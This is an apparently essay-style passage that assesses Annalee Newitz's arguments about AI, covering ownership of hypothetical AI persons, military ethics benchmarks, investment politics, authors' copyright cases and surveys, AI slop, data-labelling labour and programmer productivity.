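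Stronger evidence for Newitz's suspicion comes from outside the book. In January 2023, shortly before the episode, Bostrom apologised for a 1996 email that used a racial slur and said that Black people were less intelligent than white people. The email is more relevant to judging Bostrom than to judging the argument about machines. In April 2024, as a guest on Our Opinions Are Correct, Bender linked AI research to *The Bell Curve* more directly. Microsoft researchers who claimed to see "sparks" of AGI in GPT-4 had taken their definition of intelligence from a 1990s newspaper statement by psychologists. Its signatories were responding to the outcry over *The Bell Curve*, and according to Bender they largely sided with the book.

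### If companies build people, they will own them

AI companies intend to own what they make, whereas nobody owns a Mind in Banks's novels, so the argument behind *Autonomous* would apply to these companies if they ever built a person. "If we take Silicon Valley at its word", Newitz told Gazetteer SF around August 2025, the industry is trying to develop new people, and the question becomes how we would treat them. Newitz thought the country would probably treat them "like immigrants", wanting them badly but denying them rights as soon as they arrived.

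Newitz had set out the argument in The Hypothesis on 4 June 2025. They listed questions that keep appearing in journalism and business plans, such as whether robots will take our jobs or rise up, and how we can make them obey. Newitz wrote that white people asked much the same about Black people under Jim Crow, as did men about women who wanted the vote. Newitz thought these questions reflected an "ownership class" that wants both to control workers by force and to have their endless care and attention. In the April 2024 podcast, they had compared AI assistants to dogs, which people call their best friends and train to "know their place". Newitz added that they didn't think anyone needed to worry yet about AI suffering as a dog does.

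*Automatic Noodle* turns this into a story. It takes place in San Francisco in the 2060s, after California has won a war of independence with the help of robot soldiers. Robots may now work and move around freely, but they cannot vote, join a union or open a bank account. Four of them start a noodle restaurant anyway, and hostile humans post many bad reviews of it. One of the four, Sweetie, used to be fixed to a customer service kiosk. Her makers gave her the upper half of what Newitz called "a cute white lady" and three legs on wheels.

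The book's world also has robots with "puppy grade" intelligence. Newitz told Lamar that the idea came from listening to AI believers who treat intelligence as a commodity that people can measure, buy and sell (*In "Automatic Noodle," The Robots Run The Restaurant*). Newitz wanted this book to be about "neighbors", not an uprising.

By 2026 Newitz had sharpened the argument. They told Worthington that people like Altman describe AGI both as a god that will lead us out of our troubles and as a commodity to sell to governments and businesses. That summer Newitz told KQED that the business model of most language model companies was to "build people and then buy and sell them". Mawhorter, a computer scientist at Wellesley College, similarly writes on his personal website that anyone who promises a post-scarcity economy through AGI is advocating slavery, perhaps without realising it.

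The weak point in Newitz's argument is the phrase "at its word". Most companies say they are building systems that do valuable work, and they don't generally say they are building people. Newitz equates the two by using Newitz's own definition of AGI instead of OpenAI's. Selling a system that does a lawyer's work but experiences nothing is no more slavery than selling a tractor. But at least one company, Anthropic, takes seriously the possibility that its systems do have experiences. It studies whether its models might have welfare that matters, and it sells access to them. Newitz's question is a fair one to ask a company in that position.

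Describing AI as both a god and a commodity also creates a real tension, although it isn't quite a contradiction. A company could own something very powerful for as long as it could control it, but the same companies warn that they might not be able to control AI. Ted Chiang noticed a similar tension in a conversation with Anders in *A.I. Stories in the Age of AI Hype* (2026). He said that enthusiasts call AI just a tool, like a hammer, and then insist that it will be transformative in a way that hammers are not.

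Anders asked Chiang whether stories about thinking machines feed the hype. Chiang replied that no writer can prevent a bad reading, but that readers are less likely to take a story for a comment on current chatbots if it is set in the distant future or an invented world. *Automatic Noodle* is instead set in San Francisco, only a few decades from now, and its robots are corporate products. These choices make the satire work, but they also make human-equivalent AI look like the industry's natural next step, which Newitz says it is not.

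### "Certified ethical" weapons

Newitz's dislike of controlling robots by rule stems from Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm a human, make it obey humans unless that would cause harm, and let it protect itself only when neither of the other laws forbids it. In February 2024, Newitz appeared with Anders on Bender and Hanna's podcast, in the episode *Asimov's Laws vs. 'AI' Death-Making* (2024), and complained that AI researchers treat these laws as dogma. Asimov's stories are about how the laws go wrong. Newitz also objected to the idea that anyone could easily turn ethics into code.

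The hosts then read out a call for proposals for ASIMOV, a programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA asked researchers for benchmarks that would "objectively and quantitatively measure the ethical difficulty" of military uses of autonomous systems, and the systems' readiness for those uses. Newitz imagined an inspector with a clipboard declaring a weapon "certified ethical", and compared the benchmarks to the scores that companies use to show that their software is secure. A flaw that hardly matters in one place can be serious in another, so a single score hides a lot, but a company can use it to rubber-stamp its product.

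That is a good account of how people misuse scores, but it is less convincing as an objection to measurement, because an army that doesn't test its systems won't know how often they pick the wrong target. DARPA was also asking for research and had not set up a licensing scheme. Newitz accepted part of this, saying that the military does not want to kill civilians and that the honest names for its aims were accuracy and low collateral damage, not ethics. They also gave "a tiny bit of credit" to a separate declaration on military AI, backed by the United States and other countries, because it called for trained operators and systems they can understand.

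Accidents can happen without an autonomous weapon. Solnit recounted a September 2026 CNN story that the US military had nearly started a war with China after a report prepared with AI wrongly stated that a Chinese ship was carrying nuclear components. A benchmark for weapons would not have caught that error, but well-trained readers might have.

### Money and politics

In the 2026 KQED interview Newitz also discussed who pays for AI. They remembered the dot-com boom of the late 1990s as silly and exuberant, but said the politics of the AI boom were "very reactionary and very anti-democratic", and mentioned the investor Peter Thiel and talk of a return to monarchy. They guessed that investors had put $200 billion into AI in San Francisco over six years, and asked what part of that sum could have done for public transport or a smart electricity grid. Newitz called spending it on language models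 "a political choice". They saw the hope of feeding a machine all human writing and asking it what people are as another political choice, and called it a way of avoiding voting.

Newitz had heard that Anthropic's products really help programmers. They did not want investment to stop, but they wanted some of the money to go to universities that study how AI affects people.

The evidence here is mostly Newitz's experience of one city. Not everyone who works on AI or invests in it shares Thiel's politics. Private investors also funded railways and smartphones without asking voters, so if that makes the AI boom undemocratic, most new industries are undemocratic too. The claim is stronger when it is about scale, because a few companies are making hard-to-reverse decisions that affect nearly everyone.

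The AI critics Blix and Glimmer, in *Deflating "Hype" Won't Save Us*, agree that there is plenty of hype, which they define as a "lie of exaggeration". But they object that calling something hype only makes the technical claim that a product can't do what its seller says. They argue that getting rid of all the hype would solve hardly any problems. Their clearest example is a US State Department programme that uses AI to scan social media posts and cancel visas. The software flags the wrong people, but its errors serve the government's purpose because they make everyone afraid to speak.

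Blix and Glimmer list "declaring AI doomerism advertising" among the habits they find inadequate, and Newitz did almost exactly that in 2023. The objection applies much less to Newitz's later arguments about ownership and investment, which would still matter if every product worked as advertised. The objection also goes a little too far, since exposing an exaggeration helps a customer who is about to pay for a robot lawyer. But Blix and Glimmer point out that the real audience for the sales pitch is investors and employers. Workers hear the same pitch as a threat, which employers can use to hold down pay even if the software would do the job worse.

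## What does Newitz say generative AI does to writers and other workers?

Newitz thinks that AI companies have taken writers' work without permission, and that arguments about future machines distract from people working now. Newitz's main concerns for writers are consent and pay, and writers have already used a strike and a lawsuit to win part of what Newitz wants.

### Credit, pay and copyright

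On 5 August 2023, New Scientist published Newitz's column about the threat AI poses to people who make a living from creative work. Mckeown, Keyne and colleagues (2023) responded in letters printed two weeks later. One promised never to gain as much from "a Newitz-themed AI generator" as from Newitz, though an editor who has to cut a budget may not feel the same loyalty.

Newitz discussed writers' pay a month later, in the Our Opinions Are Correct episode *The Creativity Fallacy*. Hollywood's screenwriters were on strike, and one demand was that studios not credit AI as an author. Newitz explained that screenwriters move up the pay scale only by earning credits, and that a studio that credited a program would not have to pay anyone. Later that month, without any new law, the writers negotiated a contract that ended the strike. Under it, AI cannot count as a writer and a studio cannot make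 a writer use AI.

In the same episode Newitz described the lawsuits against OpenAI and Meta as claims by writers and artists that the models steal their ideas and regurgitate them in slightly different form. But copyright doesn't protect ideas, only the particular way someone expresses them. The American cases have therefore mostly been about whether companies could copy whole books for training under "fair use", a rule that allows some copying without permission, especially if the copier makes something new that doesn't replace the original.

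By August 2025 Newitz was more forceful. They told Gazetteer SF that they had "extreme empathy" for fellow members of the Freelancers Union who object to what AI companies do with content. Newitz wanted people to sue the companies, boycott them and write regulations to stop them from "harvesting our work".

The courts have given writers only part of this. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that Anthropic's use of books to train its models was fair use, but that downloading millions of pirated copies to keep in a library was not. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 books, and Alsup gave the settlement preliminary approval that September. The settlement covers books but not the articles that many freelancers earn their living from, and it gives writers no say over future training. Under Alsup's ruling, a company that buys and scans one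 copy of each book owes the author nothing more.

Two days after that ruling, another judge in the same court, Vince Chhabria, decided a similar case in Meta's favour, but only because the authors had brought too little evidence. Chhabria thought training without permission would often be illegal, because people can use a model to flood the market with competing books. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to complaining that schools teach children to write well. In October 2025 a New York judge let authors continue with a separate claim that ChatGPT's summaries of their novels were too close to the originals.

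Lawsuits have worked well against piracy but much less well against AI training itself. If Newitz wants to stop the training, regulation is the more important of their proposals.

### What writers report

Many novelists share Newitz's worries. According to the University of Cambridge's *Half of UK novelists believe AI is likely to replace their work*, Clementine Collett surveyed 258 published novelists between February and May 2025, along with 74 literary agents and people who work in fiction publishing. Of the novelists, 51% thought AI was likely to replace their work entirely, and 59% knew that companies had trained models on their work without permission or payment. Thirty-nine percent said generative AI had already reduced their income, and 85% expected it to reduce their future income.

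The first and last of these figures are forecasts, and novelists have no special ability to predict what AI will do. The 59% is easier to check, because The Atlantic published a search tool for one of the pirate libraries in March 2025, while the survey was under way. The 39% is the most important figure because it concerns something that has already happened, although the novelists had to judge the cause themselves.

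The median British author earned only £7,000 in 2022. Collett explained that most authors depend on other work, such as copywriting and translation, and that this work is quickly disappearing. AI can therefore make it harder for people to write novels even if it never produces a good one.

A third of the novelists used AI in their writing, mostly for tasks such as looking up information, but 97% were extremely negative about AI writing whole novels. Among all the respondents, 86% wanted companies to ask permission before using a work and to pay for it. Nearly half the novelists wanted a writers' union or society to handle the licences. Licensing is milder than a boycott because it would let companies keep harvesting writers' work if they paid for it.

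*Precarity and Solidarity* (Lamb, Brown and Grossman, 2024) looked at which writers are most exposed. In May 2024, the researchers surveyed 137 people who had earned any money from fiction, recruiting them through online writers' groups and Lamb's own social media account. Lamb is openly queer and disabled, and more than 60% of the respondents were queer and a similar share disabled, far more than among writers in general. The researchers used this to compare 54 writers who were both queer and disabled with 75 who were not.

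The queer and disabled writers had a median income from fiction of $695.50 a year, compared with $3,000 for the others. They were also more pessimistic about AI. 72% called its effects on the industry very negative, compared with 52% of the others, a difference that would rarely arise by chance. But only 13% of the queer and disabled group thought AI had caused most of the recent changes in their trade, while 58% chose "somewhat". 75% of the group expected it to become harder for writers in general to make money over the next five years, but only 42% expected that for themselves.

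The sample is too unusual to represent all fiction writers, but it suggests that AI is adding to an existing problem, since most of these writers earned very little from fiction anyway. Lamb and colleagues also found that writers were discouraging the use of AI in publishing by whatever informal means they had, and saw this as self-protection rather than automatic resistance to change. Newitz's call for a boycott fits that description.

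### "Thunks" and the purpose of books

Newitz would probably object to machine-written books even if the companies paid for their training data. On Bender and Hanna's podcast in February 2024, the hosts read out a social media post by the technologist Peter Wang, who predicted that publishers would replace books with "thunks", nuggets of thought that interact with the reader. Anyone who still wanted to read straight through could have a text generated to suit what they already knew.

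Newitz said Wang's proposal reflected a common Silicon Valley fantasy in which each person watches a film tailored to them and nobody watches the same one together. They said this treats stories like medicine, as if everyone needed their own version. Newitz also found it funny that Wang made the proposal by writing to other people. Newitz said books do that too: "It's a human telling other humans about human stuff."

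This argument is strong for novels and memoirs but weaker for manuals and textbooks. Many people open a manual or textbook only to find something out, and a version fitted to what they already know might serve them better.

The argument is also hard to reconcile with what Newitz had said five months earlier on Our Opinions Are Correct, when they discussed a century of theories of authorship. In 1946 the critics Wimsatt and Beardsley argued that readers should ignore what an author meant and find the meaning in the text. In the late 1960s Roland Barthes went further in "The Death of the Author". Newitz said that the theorists who followed were in a way "anticipating AI creativity", because they treated meaning as arbitrary and related texts, rather than authors, to one another. Newitz liked some of this, saying that once they publish a book, "it's not my book anymore".

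But if readers make the meaning, they can also make it from a machine's text. Newitz's answer in that episode was that people can make a familiar idea respond to new historical and cultural circumstances in a way that an AI might not. That claim is about ability, so a better model could prove it wrong. The 2024 argument doesn't depend on how well a program writes, because a reader who wants to hear from another person won't get that from a program.

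Newitz is also wary of attempts to settle the matter with a test. They opened the 2023 episode by attacking a paper in Scientific Reports, for which researchers gave people and GPT models 30 seconds to think of creative uses for a rope, a box, a pencil and a candle. The models did better on average, but the best people outperformed them. The researchers scored answers partly by how far their meaning was from that of the object, and threw out human answers they considered illogical. Newitz asked whether one person's illogical answer might be another person's creativity. Human judges also rated the answers, so the scoring was not entirely mechanical, but thinking up uses for a candle is a very different task from writing a novel.

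### AI slop and the return to print

Science fiction magazines were among the first to receive AI slop, low-quality machine-made material that people publish or send out in bulk. In Intelligencer's *The Internet’s AI Slop Problem Is Only Going to Get Worse*, Neil Clarke, the founder of Clarkesworld, recalled that submissions started rising quickly in late 2022. A typical one began "In the year 2250-something", introduced three scientists who could save the Earth, and then skipped to after they had saved it. Bad stories like these harm writers even if nobody publishes them, because an editor has to get through them to find the real ones.

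Newitz told KQED in 2026 that they expected a backlash against language from places people consider "polluted by AI slop". They predicted that people would gather more in bars, libraries and schools, and would want objects that obviously came from a person. Newitz said that if they handed you a scribbled, cut-up zine (a small homemade magazine), you would think, "That's definitely Annalee."

Madrigal pointed out that anyone can print words that an AI wrote. Publishing has already run into this problem. Kill Your Darlings' *Writing in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* lists several AI controversies from 2026, including Hachette's decision to pull the novel *Shy Girl* and doubts about the originality of a regional winner of the Commonwealth Short Story Prize. Readers trust a zine because they know who gave it to them, but they don't have that assurance with a book from a large publisher.

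Some writers and editors are nevertheless moving in the direction Newitz predicted. The magazine Current Affairs committed itself to "remaining handmade" in *Why We're Banning AI*. Robin Sloan printed 1,000 copies of a zine that suggests ways for artists to frustrate AI scrapers, the programs that collect training data from the Web. According to Gazetteer SF's *print is forever*, Sloan tested lettering on several AI models until he beat them all with an absurdly ornate blackletter typeface.

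Newitz is editor-in-chief of the revived Starlog, a magazine about science fiction films and television that ran for 374 issues from 1976 to 2009. In an email to Liptak, quoted in *Legendary magazine Starlog is being resurrected*, Newitz wrote that Abhi Goel, one of the owners, had promised independence, "with no AI slop or corporate strings attached", and had let Newitz shape the contents however they wanted. Newitz explained that fans can now find news and event listings online, so a print magazine should offer deeply researched and well-illustrated essays.

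The magazine came out. Colangelo (2026), in *The Ultimate Sci-Fi Bible is Back*, described it as a 100-page annual and gave the date as 13 November. Starlog (2026) then listed the issue as shipping, priced at $19.99. It has pieces on space farms and wooden satellites, and a laser scientist grades the lasers in science fiction.

Starlog's one print issue a year is weak evidence of a general return to print, because nostalgia for a famous old title could sell it just as well as dislike of AI could. Starlog also runs a weekly podcast and newsletter online.

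People have complained about floods of bad writing before. Scientific American compared slop to the output of Grub Street, the part of London where poor writers in the early 1700s turned out pamphlets, satires and sensational stories. The elite mocked them, but they built the first modern freelance economy, and Samuel Johnson made an early living there. The comparison is a useful warning against panic, but it leaves out Newitz's main concern, which is that writers earned money from Grub Street's output and don't from slop.

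### Kenyan data workers and workers' rights

Newitz is also concerned about the workers who help make AI. In the March 2023 episode of Our Opinions Are Correct, Anders described a Time investigation into workers in Kenya who earned about $1.30 to $2 an hour keeping violent and hateful material out of ChatGPT. Newitz concluded that "the business of value loading is being outsourced to low paid workers in Kenya". "Value loading" is Bostrom's term for giving an AI human values.

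Time's report supports what Newitz said about pay, but the job was narrower than they suggested. Workers at an outsourcing firm called Sama read and labelled passages about subjects such as sexual abuse and torture, and OpenAI used the labels to train a filter. Sama ended the work by early 2022, months before ChatGPT came out, so nobody in this group was adjusting the chatbot in 2023. Newitz's main point was still right, because a product that looked automatic depended on badly paid people, some of whom told Time that the material had left them traumatised. Newitz had seen similar hidden labour before at Ashley Madison, where staff wrote the bots' profiles by hand.

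In mid-2026 Worthington asked whether it was worth discussing rules and rights for AGI. Newitz called that "a distraction from a conversation around worker rights", because people always talk about AI in the context of a workplace, asking whether it should replace workers or how much workers should use it. Newitz wanted protections for workers and consumers, and rules on how language models take in surveillance data, copyrighted works, state records and medical data. They added that they object only to work that people are forced to do. The robots in *Automatic Noodle* want jobs they enjoy.

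People don't always discuss AI as a workplace matter. Newitz had spent much of an hour discussing autonomous weapons with Bender and Hanna. The two conversations are also hard to separate. Worthington introduced the interview with Amazon's June 2026 announcement of warehouse robots that take spoken instructions and the company's plan to automate 75% of its operations. Warehouse workers' bargaining power in ten years will depend partly on what such machines can do by then, so anyone who cares about workers' rights has a reason to follow AI forecasts.

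The list of rules is more convincing because it deals with existing systems. Some protections are already in place. Newitz welcomed a "small win" in 2024, when a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a bereaved passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares. The airline had argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. Medical data is less well protected, because the main American health privacy law covers hospitals, insurers and their contractors, but generally not chatbot companies whose users describe their symptoms.

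### Programmers and the calculator

Newitz's most favourable comment on AI is about programming. In the 2026 KQED interview, they compared the help that programmers report getting from AI to what a calculator would have done in the 19th century, saying that it gets people to a certain point and they can then build on it. But Newitz also complained that too much investment has led companies to stuff AI into every product and service, including places where "it's actually hindering productivity rather than bolstering it".

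Evidence from 2025 supported the complaint more than the concession. METR ran a trial with 16 experienced programmers working on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly allowed or barred AI for each of 246 tasks. The programmers took 19% longer with AI, yet believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster. People can be badly wrong about how much a tool helps them, which is also a reason to be careful with accounts like the ones Newitz had heard.

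The tools have improved a lot since then. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner described moving about 535,000 lines of code from one programming language to another in 11 days, with one engineer supervising Claude. Anthropic owns the project, so it had good reason to publicise a success, and AI is better suited to translating a program that already works than to deciding what to build. Even so, a job of that size would once have taken a team many months. Newitz's concession now looks too small, because Claude did most of the task, while a calculator does only one step.

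The comparison is also less comforting than it sounds, because calculating machines eventually ended the job of "computer", which people once did with pencil and paper. Newitz mentioned programmers "crying" that they no longer needed to do what they had trained to do. The youngest programmers may have the most to lose. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), Erik Brynjolfsson and colleagues at Stanford University found in payroll records that employment of American software developers aged 22 to 25 had fallen by nearly 20% from its peak in late 2022. Higher interest rates and earlier overhiring may explain some of the decline.

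The gains from AI are still hard to see in the wider economy. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026), estimated that building data centres had raised American GDP by about 0.3%, or about 0.6% including the effects of the accompanying stock market boom. Most of the money goes on imports. Furman called the signs of higher productivity "debatable and not large". His findings fit Newitz's view that investment has run far ahead of usefulness, but they don't show that AI is slowing people down. The national figures would look much the same whether AI were wasting time in many offices or most companies hadn't yet learned to use it.
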